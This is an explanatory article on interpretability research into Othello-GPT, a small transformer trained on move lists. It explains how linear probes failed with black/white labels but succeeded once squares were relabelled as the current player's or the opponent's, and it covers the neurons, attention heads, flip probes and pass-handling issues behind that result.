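# Board state in an Othello-playing transformer: how relabelling the squares turned a failed linear probe into a successful one

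## What was the model trained to do, and what does a probe measure?

Othello-GPT is a small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It predicts moves in the board game Othello and was trained only on lists of moves. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) built it for *Emergent World Representations* to study a debate about what language models learn when they are trained only to predict the next item in a sequence. They might learn a long list of surface regularities, or they might form some internal model of the process that generates the sequences. For Othello, that process is a board with rules, and a short program can work out the true board after any list of moves. Researchers can therefore compare the numbers inside the network with the true state of each square.

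Researchers usually make this comparison with a probe, a small classifier that takes those internal numbers as input. The simplest kind, a linear probe, failed on Othello-GPT in 2022 but succeeded in 2023, after researchers changed the categories they trained it to predict.

### The rules of Othello

Two players, Black and White, play Othello on an 8×8 board with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. The game starts with two discs of each colour in the centre, and Black moves first. To move, a player places a disc of their own colour on an empty square so that one or more opposing discs lie in an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. The player then turns over the flanked discs. The World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello* require the player to flip every flanked disc, in every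 direction, even if they would rather leave it. Flips do not cause further flips, and a line cannot skip over one of the player's own discs to capture more beyond it.

A player must move if they can flank any of the opponent's discs. Otherwise they pass, and the opponent moves again. The game ends when neither player can move, which can happen before the board is full, and the player with more discs wins.

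Discs never leave their squares, so a square goes from empty to occupied at most once. A disc's colour can change many times, sometimes because of a move several squares away. Working out the colours from the list of moves alone therefore requires replaying the game, but working out which squares are occupied is much easier. A square is occupied if it is one of the four central squares or appears in the list, and Li and colleagues point out that a linear function of the input can compute this.

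### The task

Li and colleagues treat a game as a sentence and a move as a word. The vocabulary has 60 words, one for each square except the four in the centre, where nobody can play. A4 is word 4 and H6 is word 58. The input does not mark which player made which move. The model's weights start at random values, and nothing in the input indicates that C4 is next to B4, or that there is a board at all. In The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, Kenneth Li compares the model to a crow outside a window that hears two players call out their moves but cannot see the board.

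In training, the model receives the moves so far and assigns a probability to every possible next move. If the move that actually came next had probability p, the penalty is −log p, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce the average penalty. In a full game of 60 moves, the model takes the first 59 as input and predicts the second through the sixtieth, each from the moves before it. The penalty depends only on the probabilities assigned to the actual moves, so a model that predicted them equally well without representing the board would score the same.

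The model was trained on 20 million synthetic games of legal but otherwise random play. Li and colleagues also trained a second model on about 112,000 championship games, but the later work on linear probes uses the random-play model, which is usually what people mean by Othello-GPT. Li and colleagues' paper describes the synthetic games as a uniform sample of the leaves of the game tree, which would favour moves that lead to many possible endings. Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, says each move was chosen uniformly at random from the legal ones, which would give a different distribution. Nanda's description is probably the accurate one, because Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, tested a public corpus of 990,623 synthetic Othello games and found no common five-move opening after which the next move departed detectably from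 a uniform choice.

If all legal moves are equally likely, the best possible prediction gives each legal move the same probability and every other move zero, regardless of which moves are good strategy. Before the first move, Black has four legal options (C5, D6, E3 and F4 in Li and colleagues' layout), so each should get a probability of one quarter. If Black plays C5, White has three legal replies, C4, C6 and E6, and each should get one third.

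That set of legal moves depends only on the current board and whose turn it is, so a model that worked out both could ignore the rest of the history. It would need the turn as well as the board, because if it were somehow Black's turn again after C5, the legal moves on the same board would be E3, F3 and F4, none of which are among White's three. The trained model's top prediction is almost always a legal move, which is why it makes sense to look for a representation of the board inside it.

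### Inside the model

An activation is any number that the network computes on the way from input to output. Othello-GPT has eight layers and about 25 million weights. For every move in the game, it keeps a vector of 512 activations, which the layers update one after another. This vector is called the residual stream, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the now standard account of transformers in terms of it.

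The vector starts out as the embedding of the move just played, a list of 512 learned numbers that stands for that square. Each layer then adds to it in two steps. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, write the steps for layer l roughly as follows, with x for the vector at one position in the game:

x_mid = x_l + (sum of the outputs of the attention heads)

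x_(l+1) = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

An attention head copies information from the vectors at earlier moves into the vector at the current move. Othello-GPT has eight heads in each layer. A mask blocks the heads from later moves, so the vector at move 20 can depend only on moves 1 to 20. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a small network that processes the vector at each move separately. After the last layer, a linear map turns the vector into one score for each possible next move.

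Attention heads and MLPs add their outputs to the residual stream, so at any depth the stream is the embedding plus the sum of everything they have contributed up to that point. As Nanda and colleagues point out, any weighted sum of its 512 numbers therefore splits exactly into one contribution from each component. Whether a linear probe works matters in large part because, if a quantity such as "D4 holds a black disc" is a weighted sum of the residual stream, a researcher can trace which parts of the model put it there.

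### Probes

To train a probe, a researcher runs the trained model on many games and saves the residual stream vector after some layer. An ordinary Othello program replays the same games and supplies the true state of each square after each move. The probe learns to predict the state of a square from the saved vector, while the model's weights stay frozen. The researcher scores the probe on examples it did not train on.

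A linear probe for one square computes

p = softmax(Wx)

where x is the 512-number vector and W is a table of learned weights with one set of 512 for each of three categories. Multiplying W by x gives three weighted sums, one score per category. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total, so the category with the highest score wins. For the whole board this comes to 64 × 3 × 512 = 98,304 weights. One can picture each set of weights as a direction in a 512-dimensional space, with the score measuring how far x extends along it. Whether the probe prefers one category to another then depends only on which side of a flat boundary x falls.

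The nonlinear probe that Li and colleagues used has one extra stage:

p = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x))

Here W₂ computes H weighted sums of x, ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero, and W₁ combines the results into three scores. Because of the ReLU, the probe's response to one feature of x can depend on another, so its decision boundaries can bend. A larger H allows more complex boundaries.

If a probe scores well, the vector contains the information in a form that a classifier of that kind can extract. This is a fairly strong claim for a linear probe, which can compute little on its own. A more powerful probe's score is harder to interpret. In Nanda's extreme example, the probe recovers the list of moves from the activations and works out the board from scratch, so its score reflects the probe's abilities and is little evidence of the model's. Li and colleagues guard against this by training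 the same probes on a copy of the network with random weights. Even the random network preserves some information about the moves, so the useful measure is how much better the probes score on the trained network.

That control doesn't show whether the model uses the information, which could be a by-product of some other calculation. Probing is, in Nanda and colleagues' words, "correlational, not causal". In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) give a reason to expect such by-products. Any network that predicts sequences efficiently, they argue, will have internal quantities that correlate with the process that produced those sequences. On the accounts of representation they discuss, an internal quantity represents something only if it also helps cause the model's successful behaviour. Testing for that requires an intervention, which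 means editing the activations while the model runs.

A bad score is harder to interpret than a good one because it applies only to one layer, one kind of probe and one set of categories, and changing any of them can change the result. Researchers routinely vary the layer and the kind of probe, but the categories tend to seem like part of the question, so it's easy to overlook that they are a choice too.

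### Two ways to label a square

The obvious way to label each square is black, white or empty. These labels are absolute, meaning they do not depend on whose turn it is. Relative labels describe each square from the point of view of the player about to move, as mine, theirs or empty. (Nanda and colleagues write "yours" for "theirs".) Both schemes label the same squares empty.

A short opening shows how the two differ. In Li and colleagues' layout, Black starts with discs on D4 and E5, and White with discs on D5 and E4. (The World Othello Federation's starting position is the mirror image, so its legal first moves differ.) Black plays C5. This traps the white disc on D5 between C5 and E5, so it flips to black. White answers C4, which traps the black disc on D4 between C4 and E4, so it flips to white.

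| Square | Start, Black to move | After C5, White to move | After C4, Black to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4 | black / mine | black / theirs | white / theirs |
| D5 | white / theirs | black / theirs | black / mine |
| E4 | white / theirs | white / mine | white / theirs |
| E5 | black / mine | black / theirs | black / mine |
| C5 | empty | black / theirs | black / theirs → mine |
| C4 | empty | empty | white / theirs |

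The last entry for C5 is simply "mine": the arrow marks the change from the column before, when White was to move.

D4 is labelled black, black, white in absolute terms and mine, theirs, theirs in relative terms. When Black plays C5, the disc on D4 stays black, but its relative label changes from mine to theirs because it is now White's turn. When White plays C4, the disc flips to white, but its relative label is still theirs because the turn has passed back to Black. In general, as long as nobody passes, a disc that isn't flipped alternates between mine and theirs, as E5 does, while a disc that is flipped is theirs both before and after the move.

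Converting between the two labelling schemes requires knowing only whether Black or White is to move, which is one bit of information (the turn bit). When Black is to move, black discs are "mine" and white discs are "theirs", and when White is to move, these labels swap. The same bit converts all 64 squares in either direction without loss, so neither scheme describes the position more fully than the other.

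Counting moves is usually enough to tell whose turn it is. Nanda and colleagues treat black as "mine" on odd timesteps and white as "mine" on even ones. A pass breaks this alternation. Nanda lists a 61st vocabulary word for passing, but Cao and colleagues found that the move lists they used don't record passes, so the same colour appears to move twice in a row. They therefore replay the game to determine the player to move, rather than relying on the move number.

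The rule for legal moves is shorter in relative labels. I can play on an empty square if an unbroken line of your discs leads from it to one of mine, and this covers both players. In absolute labels, the rule needs one version for Black and another with the colours exchanged. Still, a person looking at the board sees black, white and empty, and those labels are the natural way to write the game down. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) defines a board state in those terms, although it trains its probes on mine, yours and empty. Four years earlier, Li and colleagues also used absolute labels for their probes, and with these the linear probes failed.

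## What did the 2022 probes find?

Li and colleagues first tested the model's behaviour by giving it partial games that it had not seen in training and checking whether the move it rated most probable was legal. The model trained on random play chose an illegal move 0.01% of the time. Before training, the same network did so 93.29% of the time.

The championship model was much less reliable, making illegal moves 5.17% of the time. Its games came from two online collections, of 7,605 and 132,921 games, in which the players were presumably trying to win. Li and colleagues kept four fifths of these for training, so the synthetic training set, with 20 million games, was nearly 180 times larger. One reader, in the forum post *Large language models learn to represent the world* (2023), initially suggested that the network was too small to learn both legality and good strategy, but later decided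 that the difference in training data was the more likely explanation.

### The test for memorisation

Othello has too many possible games for the model to have stored them all, but it could have relied on long stretches of games it had seen. To test this, Li and colleagues trained another copy on 20 million synthetic games that never began with one of Black's four possible first moves. Because the starting position is symmetrical, this removed a quarter of the game tree. The new model's error rate was only 0.02%, although it had never seen any of the test sequences.

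Different orders of moves can lead to the same board, so some of the test boards may have appeared in training through a different order of moves. Li and colleagues argue that this would support their view, because a model that remembers boards rather than lists of moves must already represent boards in some way. The test is less informative about a third possibility, that the model had learned many partial rules linking particular moves. Many such rules would carry over from three openings to the fourth. Behaviour alone could not settle this, so Li and colleagues turned to probes.

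### Error rates by layer

For each layer they trained 64 separate probes, one per square, to answer black, white or empty. They used four fifths of the examples for training and measured errors on the rest. A probe that ignored the activations and always answered "empty" would be wrong 52.95% of the time, because the number of empty squares falls from 60 towards zero during a game and averages about 30 out of 64. (A footnote in the paper gives the error rate of this guess as 47%, which is really its accuracy.)

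The table gives the percentage of wrong answers after each of the eight layers.

| Layer | Linear, random weights | Linear, championship | Linear, synthetic | Nonlinear, random weights | Nonlinear, championship | Nonlinear, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 24.2 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 12.8 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 23.8 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 10.3 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 23.7 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
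| 4 | 28.0 | 23.6 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 9.4 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 23.6 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 9.8 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 28.5 | 23.7 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 23.8 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 11.4 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 24.3 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 12.4 | 4.6 |

On the synthetic model, the best linear probes got 20.4% of squares wrong, or about 13 per board, while the best nonlinear probes got 1.7% wrong, or about one per board. The nonlinear probes' error fell steadily from the first layer to the seventh, as one would expect if the network works out the board in stages. It rose again at the eighth, perhaps because the last vector only has to supply scores for the next move.

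These differences are much too large to be accidents of training. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds and found standard deviations of at most 0.1 percentage points. Nanda and colleagues later reproduced the linear probes' failure. They trained linear probes on the same model with the same absolute labels and reached about 75% accuracy at most layers, slightly below the 77 to 80% that the 2022 figures imply.

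Li and colleagues grouped the nonlinear probes' predictions by how long each square had been in its current state. For probes of moderate size, accuracy was highest when the state was neither very recent nor very old. They took this to mean that the model's representation of a square is uncertain for a while after a change, and that the model gradually loses older information.

Kenneth Li and his colleagues also treated the weights of each square's probe as a point in space, reduced the 64 points to three dimensions and drew lines between neighbouring squares. For the trained model, the result resembles a board bent into a curved surface, which Li compares in The Gradient to a cloth draped over a ball. This is weak evidence at best that the model learned the board's layout, because probes on a randomly initialised network also produced a grid, though a more jumbled one. Neighbouring squares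 tend to be in related states during a game, which could produce some of the pattern even if the model had not been trained.

### What the random network rules out

The nonlinear probes, which were trained on the true boards, might have scored well by working out the board themselves instead of reading it from the model. Melanie Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025), gives this as the reason the 2022 evidence did not impress her. She points out that a linear probe would not be powerful enough to do this.

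The random network is a direct test of a simple version of this idea, because traces of the moves reach every layer even when the weights are random. Those traces are why probes on the random network do far better than always guessing "empty". If a probe with one hidden layer could work out the board from them, it should have done so here, with the same architecture and the same boards to learn from. But at layer 7 it got 26.2% of squares wrong, compared with 1.7% on the trained network.

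Comparing the two kinds of probe leads to the same conclusion. Adding a hidden layer to the probe reduced the error by only 1.2 to 2.5 points on the random network, but by 10.6 to 20.5 points on the trained network, depending on the network layer probed. The extra capacity was of little use without the information that training had added to the activations.

The control also helps address possible overlap between the training and test data. Li and colleagues appear to have split individual positions at random, not whole games, so a probe could be trained on one position and tested on the next position from the same game. Any advantage from this would also have helped the probes on the random network.

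But the control does not show that the trained network had fully computed the board state. Training might have made the moves and their order easier to extract, or it might have produced partial results that the probe then combined. In both cases the probe would do well on the trained network and badly on the random one, even though it was doing part of the computation itself. The control therefore rules out that the probe computed the board state entirely from information that any network with this architecture would pass along, but it does not show how much of the computation the trained network did.

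The 2023 forum post raises a specific version of this worry, that the probe may have reconstructed the board from the set of legal moves. That set reveals a good deal about the board, and a model that predicts legal moves must contain it in some form. If the probe did rely on it, the probe's success would add little to the fact that the model plays legally. The random-network control doesn't address this, because a random network doesn't compute legal moves. Still, this is unlikely to be the full explanation. With ten squares empty, there are at most 1,024 possible sets of legal moves, but vastly more possible colourings of the 54 discs on the board. A probe using only the legal moves would probably get many more than one square per board wrong.

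In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025), three of the original researchers, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, turned the reasoning behind the control into a general criterion. They require that the function that reads a world model from the activations come from a class of simple functions fixed in advance. Otherwise, a successful readout may show only that the input contained enough information and that the network did not destroy it. They also suggest testing a random network. If no function in the same class can recover the same quantity from the random network's activations, the trained network is probably transforming its input in a nontrivial way. Their examples of simple classes include linear functions and two-layer networks with a limited number of units, so a small nonlinear probe can meet this standard.

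The control matters just as much for the linear probes, which reached almost 80% accuracy on the trained network but also 71 to 73% on a random one. Much of both scores comes from telling empty squares from occupied ones. Training the network improved the linear probes' accuracy by only 4.8 to 7.4 points, which Li and colleagues call marginal. The 2023 replication reports a much lower random-network baseline of 34 to 37%, which would make the linear probes look far more successful. That baseline is hard to accept, and the 2022 one is better to use, because a probe could score 47% by always answering "empty", and a working probe should at least learn to give the most common answer.

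### Why the representation looked nonlinear

Li and colleagues inferred that the trained models contained information about the board, because nonlinear probes could read it. The same probes failed on a random network, so they concluded that training had produced this information. Linear probes failed at every layer of both trained models, so they concluded that the information was not in linear form. When presenting the linear results, they say only that if the model represents the board, the representation has no simple linear form. In the paper's conclusion, they go further and describe the representation as apparently "nonlinear in an essential way".

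This was a reasonable reading of the evidence, because the experiments had varied the layer, the training data and the complexity of the probe, and only the complexity made a large difference. However, they had not varied the labels. The linear probes had failed to find whether each square was black, white or empty, but the conclusion was about the board state in general.

In 2023, Nanda described two possible explanations for why nonlinear probes succeeded where linear ones failed, neither of which required questioning the labels.

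One possible explanation was that the model stored the colours in a nonlinear code. For example, the vectors for "D4 is black" might form a cluster, with the vectors for "D4 is white" in a shell around it. A linear probe would fail because no flat boundary can separate the two groups. The model could still use such a code because its later layers also contain nonlinear steps. On this account, the nonlinear probe reads the colours in the form the model uses to store them.

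The other possibility was that the model stored different features, each of them linear, and the nonlinear probe computed the colour from them. Suppose, as an illustration, that the model had a separate direction for each time D4 was flipped. The disc would have its original colour after an even number of flips and the other colour after an odd number. A linear probe computes only a weighted sum, which cannot in general separate odd from even, but a probe with a hidden layer can. The model's code would then be linear, and only the probe would be nonlinear. The linear probes would have failed because the researchers had trained them to predict a quantity that the model did not store directly.

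Nanda cared about the difference because he expected networks to represent features as directions in activation space, an idea known as the linear representation hypothesis. Many of the methods for tracing a quantity back to the parts of the model that produced it rely on this, and they don't work if the quantity is stored in a shell around a cluster. A clear case of a nonlinear code in such a small model would have made him noticeably more pessimistic about reverse-engineering larger ones.

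### Why the edits seemed to favour a nonlinear code

Li and colleagues also intervened on the model, using gradient descent to change its activations until the nonlinear probe decoded a different board. The model's predictions then shifted to the moves that were legal on the new board, even when no legal game could have produced that board.

After an edit changed the colour that the probe read for a disc, the later layers responded as if the disc had changed colour. If the probe had been computing the colour itself, from features that the model used for something else, the predictions would probably have stayed the same or turned into nonsense. The model therefore seemed to use the same quantity that the probe read, and the only known way to read it was nonlinear. Nanda had leaned towards a linear code of simpler features before seeing the edits, but he took them as moderate evidence for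 a truly nonlinear code.

The edits are good evidence that the probe had found something the model uses, but much weaker evidence about whether it was stored in a linear or a nonlinear form. The gradient shows how to change the activations to change the probe's output, and it passes through the probe's hidden layer back to whatever features the probe relies on. If those features were linear and the model also used them to choose its moves, the edit would have changed them too, and the model would have responded in the same way.

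Nanda later heard second-hand that Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and Martin Wattenberg, one of the 2022 paper's authors, had disagreed about which explanation was right. By this account, Olah had predicted that the probe was doing computation on top of an underlying linear representation, while Wattenberg thought the model had learned a nonlinear one. Wattenberg later co-authored the 2023 paper that reported a linear representation in the same model.

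## How was the relative labelling found, and what did it change?

In March 2023, Nanda spent about 20 hours trying to work out how Othello-GPT computes its moves. He had not set out to test other labels, but got the idea of relabelling the board while trying to explain the behaviour of a single neuron. He published an unusually full account of the process, including the parts where he was stuck.

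### From one changed move to one neuron

Early on, Nanda plotted the attention patterns, which show how strongly each head draws on each earlier move. Some heads drew only on moves of the same parity as the current one, so at an even-numbered move they used only even-numbered moves. This was the first clue to the relative labelling, though he says he did not notice it at the time.

He then tried activation patching, which means running a model on two nearly identical inputs, copying one activation from the first run into the second, and measuring how much of the first run's output returns. If the inputs differ in only one respect, the activations that help restore that output are the ones that carry the difference.

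Two such inputs are hard to find in Othello, because changing an early move alters the rest of the game and can make later moves illegal. Nanda therefore took the first 30 moves of an arbitrary game and changed only the 30th, from H0 to G0. (He numbers the columns from 0, so his H0 is H1 in Li and colleagues' layout.) The next player could legally play C0 after H0 but not after G0, so the model's score for C0 showed how far a patch had restored the original game.

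Nanda also counts layers from 0, so his layer 5 is the sixth of eight. When he patched whole layers, the MLPs in layers 0, 5 and 6 had large effects, while most other components had almost none. The model has about 16,000 MLP neurons, too many to patch individually in the time he had, so he tried those whose activations differed most between the two runs. Patching neuron 1393 in layer 5 alone restored about 75% of the difference. The neuron's direct contribution to the C0 score was much smaller, so part of its effect must have passed through later layers.

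Neuron 1393 was enough to restore most of the C0 score in this one game, but the reverse test found no single neuron that was necessary. In that test, Nanda replaced individual neurons in the original run with their values from the altered run. He suspects the model has backups because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy.

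To find out what the neuron responded to, Nanda ran the model on 50 games, about 3,000 positions, and looked at the 30 positions where the neuron was most active. Some had a black disc on D1 and a white disc on E2, and others had the reverse. Within a game the neuron tended to be active on every other move, but in some games these were Black's turns and in others White's. Nanda then reversed the colours on alternate moves before averaging the boards, which showed that D1 always held a disc of the player who had just moved and E2 always held a disc of the player about to move.

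C0, D1 and E2 lie next to each other on a diagonal. If C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine, I can play C0 and capture the disc on D1. The neuron strongly raises the score for C0, so it seems to detect one of the many configurations that make this move legal. This would also explain why the last move mattered in the patching experiment. G0 lies on the other diagonal through E2, so a disc played there could have flipped E2, which had to be mine for C0 to capture D1.

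Describing the same neuron takes one case with relative labels but two with absolute labels: white on D1 and black on E2 when Black is to play, and black on D1 and white on E2 when White is to play.

Even the relative description is incomplete. When Nanda checked more positions, almost all those with high activations had the expected diagonal, but so did many with negative activations. The neuron also slightly raises the score for D1, which makes no sense if D1 is occupied. These gaps matter for understanding the neuron, but much less for the idea it suggested, because Nanda could test that idea without the neuron.

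A few other neurons made sense only with the colours reversed on alternate moves. Nanda wrote in his notes, "Maybe linear probes suck because it's turn based". He was still thinking in terms of the next and previous player. He credits Chris Olah with the simpler description, "my colour" and "their colour".

### Separate probes for odd and even moves

Nanda kept the labels black, white and empty, and trained separate linear probes on odd and even positions. He thought the obvious test, relabelling every board and training one probe on all the moves, would be more trouble to code. He counts the first move as position 0, so Black is to play at the odd positions. If nobody passes, "mine" means black at every odd position and white at every even one. Splitting the data therefore had the same effect as relabelling it.

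He trained the probes on four million synthetic games, using the residual stream after layer 6, the seventh of eight layers. Both probes were nearly perfect. The odd probe also worked fairly well on even positions if he swapped its black and white predictions, although it was less accurate in the corners.

The probes' directions are more informative than their accuracy. For each square, Nanda subtracted the weights for white from the weights for black to get a single direction separating the two colours. The odd probe's direction was nearly the negative of the even probe's. If the model stored absolute colours linearly, both probes should have found roughly the same direction, because a black disc would be represented the same way on either player's turn. Storing whether a disc belongs to the player about to move should instead produce opposite directions.

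Nanda acknowledged several shortcuts. He had never trained a probe before and guessed the settings. He chose layer 6 because it seemed late enough to be safe, and later found that the model had mostly computed the board state by layer 4. He measured accuracy on only 100 games. He also left out the first and last five moves, partly because the model behaved strangely there (the residual stream's norm at the first move is about 20 times its norm at any other). He noted that this made his task somewhat easier than that of Li and colleagues. He excluded all games with passes or fewer than 60 moves.

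He also found that the direction an accurate probe finds does not always represent only the property being probed. Several neurons in layer 4 seemed to be computing whether particular squares were empty, which surprised him because the model should be able to compute this much earlier. The probe's "empty" directions overlapped with the directions the model uses to score its next moves. Legal moves are always on empty squares, so a high move score can help a late-layer probe predict that a square is empty. This doesn't undermine the result about colours, but it is a reason not to assume that the model itself uses every direction a probe finds to represent the probed property.

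The weekend work took many shortcuts, so its results could have been wrong in detail. But the main result was too large for any of the shortcuts to explain easily, and a more careful version of the work followed within months.

### The same comparison at each layer

Andrew Lee ran all the experiments for the full paper, which Nanda and colleagues presented at a workshop in December 2023. He used the original model and trained a single set of linear probes per layer to classify each square as mine, yours or empty. The training data came from 3.5 million games, although the probes converged after about 100,000 samples. He tested them on 1,000 held-out games. Accuracy reached up to 99.6% with relative labels, compared with about 75% with absolute labels.

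Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own eight-layer model on synthetic games and made the same comparison. Their results were almost identical, so the finding is unlikely to have depended on one training run or one team's code.

Their figures are also easier to compare layer by layer, because the rows in Nanda and colleagues' table do not appear to line up. The columns run from x⁰ to x⁷, and the paper defines x⁰ as the residual stream before any layer has acted. In the x⁰ column, the linear probe scores 62.2% with absolute labels and 90.9% with relative ones. The second figure cannot belong to that point in the stream, where the vector contains only the latest move and its place in the sequence. The same paper reports 76.8% accuracy there at telling empty squares from occupied ones, and a probe that sorted 90.9% of squares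 correctly into all three categories would get at least 90.9% right on this easier task.

The relative row instead matches Hazineh and colleagues' results for layers 1 to 8 to within 0.1 points. The absolute rows do seem to begin at the embedding, since the nonlinear probe's score in the x¹ column, 88.6%, is close to the 88.7% implied by Li and colleagues' error rate after layer 1. The table below therefore moves the relative row along by one layer and omits the absolute score at the embedding.

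| Layer | Absolute, Hazineh and colleagues | Relative, Hazineh and colleagues | Absolute, Nanda and colleagues | Relative, Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7% | 90.8% | 74.8% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 94.8% | 74.9% | 94.8% |
| 3 | 75.7% | 97.1% | 75.0% | 97.2% |
| 4 | 75.7% | 98.3% | 75.0% | 98.3% |
| 5 | 75.6% | 99.1% | 74.9% | 99.0% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 99.5% | 74.8% | 99.4% |
| 7 | 74.9% | 99.5% | 74.4% | 99.6% |
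| 8 | 74.9% | 99.5% | not reported | 99.5% |

The first comparison, across the original columns, suggests a gain of almost 29 points from relabelling. Comparing the two labellings at the same layer gives a smaller gain, which rises from about 15 points after layer 1 to about 25 points after layer 8, but doesn't change the conclusion.

With relative labels, the linear probes' accuracy rises through most of the network, as it did for the nonlinear probes in 2022. With absolute labels it stays nearly flat and even falls slightly, so those scores alone give no sign that the model builds up a picture of the board. Compared layer by layer, linear probes with relative labels also do slightly better than nonlinear probes with absolute labels at each of the first seven layers, with 99.6% against 98.3% at layer 7.

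As in 2022, most of the 75% accuracy probably comes from recognising empty squares. Nanda and colleagues found that the model has nearly all the information about which squares are empty after the first set of attention heads, where their probe separates empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy. About 47% of squares in the 2022 data were empty. A probe that got all of those right and scored 75% overall would be right on only 28 of the remaining 53 percentage points, so it would name the colour of a disc correctly about 53% of the time, which is little better than chance. A probe that scores 99.5% overall must be right about at least 99% of the discs.

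Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured both linear probes again and got 74% with absolute labels and 99% with relative ones. He compared them with a predictor that assigns each disc to the player who placed it and ignores flipping, the central rule of the game. The predictor gets 80% with absolute labels, which is better than the absolute probe. It gets 81% with relative labels, so relabelling barely makes the task easier, and easier categories don't explain why the relative probe scores so much higher. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, also report 99% for linear probes with relative labels.

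### Heads for each player's moves, and a code for flips

The relative labelling explained the heads that Nanda had seen at the start of his investigation. Suppose nobody has passed and White has just made move 20, so Black is about to play. One kind of head draws on moves 19, 17, 15 and so on, all made by Black. After move 21 it is White's turn, and the same head draws on moves 20, 18, 16 and so on, all made by White. In both cases it draws on the moves of the player about to play, whereas a head that tracked Black's moves would always draw on the odd-numbered ones.

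Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that collect "my" moves and others that collect "your" moves. The first layer has two heads of the first type and three of the second. Hazineh and colleagues classified the heads in every layer of their model and found that these two types make up about 62% of the first layer, 75% of the second, almost all of the third and fourth, and 87% of the fifth and sixth. In the last two layers the share drops to between 20% and 27%, and more heads attend mainly to the first or most recent moves. Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the model has largely finished computing the board state by then.

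This evidence is useful because it does not depend on a probe. A linear probe finds the direction that best predicts the labels a researcher supplies, but the attention patterns come from the model itself, which was not explicitly trained to separate moves by player. However, a disc may no longer belong to the player who placed it, because later moves can flip it. The heads therefore show that the model separates the moves in its input by whether the current player made them, but they do not show that it goes on to represent the board in the same relative terms.

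Nanda and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict which squares had just flipped from one colour to the other. Only a few squares flip on any move, so a probe could score well on accuracy by always answering "not flipped". They therefore report the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted flips that are real with the share of real flips that the probe finds. This score rises from about 75 at the earliest point they tested to 97 at the best point. Edits along the directions the probes found also change the model's choice of moves, so the model seems to use this information.

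"Flipped" is another category that doesn't mention black or white. It also fits the relative labels, because in a game without passes a disc keeps its label from one turn to the next only when it is flipped. A program could therefore update a relative board using only the new move and the list of flips.

Othello-GPT cannot work through a whole game this way, because one update per layer would take about 60 layers and it has eight. It has to compute the boards at all positions in parallel. Nanda and colleagues were surprised that the model encodes flips at all, and they treat this as a hint about how the rest of the calculation works. Nanda had earlier noticed, in one game, that the MLPs contributed most to the colours of discs the opponent had just captured. He guessed that the MLPs detect captures and the attention heads combine them across moves. The flip probe results are consistent with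 this guess but do not establish it.

### Labels after a pass

Most of these results rely on the move number to determine who plays next, but this method fails after a pass that the input does not record. If White has no legal move after Black's move 49, Black also makes move 50. From then until a second pass, the move number gives the wrong player, and relative labels based on whether it is odd or even are wrong for every disc on the board.

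The studies handled passes in different ways. Nanda removed the games that contained them. Nanda and colleagues left passes out of their summary of the rules and set the labels by odd and even timesteps. Lee and colleagues describe the labels in the same way. Hazineh and colleagues include passing in their rules, but say that the model alternates between the players according to the length of the input, and do not explain how they labelled positions after a pass. Chawla and colleagues count a pass as a move in their formal definition of the game.

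For *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin (2024) trained a new model on five million random games and relabelled each board relative to the player who was actually about to move, which he calls "more subtle than just switching every other state". His linear probes scored above 97% from layer 5 onwards, so the relative result does not depend on labelling by parity. Baldwin did not compare the two labellings or report positions after a pass separately, so it is unclear from his results whether parity would have scored worse.

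Wrong labels might partly explain why Nanda and colleagues' probes became less accurate towards the end of games. They suggest that the model may not need the full board by then, or may struggle to compute it. If their test games included passes and they labelled by parity, some of the apparent errors could have been correct readings of the true relative board. The effect on their overall score must have been small. Nearly every square is occupied late in a game, so a position with swapped labels would count as almost entirely wrong. With an average accuracy of 99.6%, fewer than one position in 200 could have had swapped labels.

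It is less clear which player Othello-GPT itself treats as moving next after a pass. Its moves suggest that it uses the correct player, because the model trained on random play almost never ranks an illegal move first, and Baldwin says passes occasionally occur in random games. A model that relied on parity would choose moves for the wrong player after a pass, though some of its mistakes might not show because a square near the end of a game can be a legal move for either side. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability the model gives to illegal moves reaches 7.1% at move 58. They classify moves that would be legal for the other player as a separate kind of violation, which is the kind that confusion after a pass would produce, but they do not isolate the positions where a pass has occurred.

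Baldwin also trained linear probes to predict which colour moves next, and they were right more than 99% of the time. He suggests that the model has a reason to learn an explicit turn variable because players sometimes pass. He also found that changing this variable in an early layer makes the model rebuild its representation of the board. But if passes are rare, a probe that used only whether the move number was odd or even could score almost as well. The intervention shows that the model uses some record of whose turn it is, but it doesn't show whether the model updates that record correctly after a pass.

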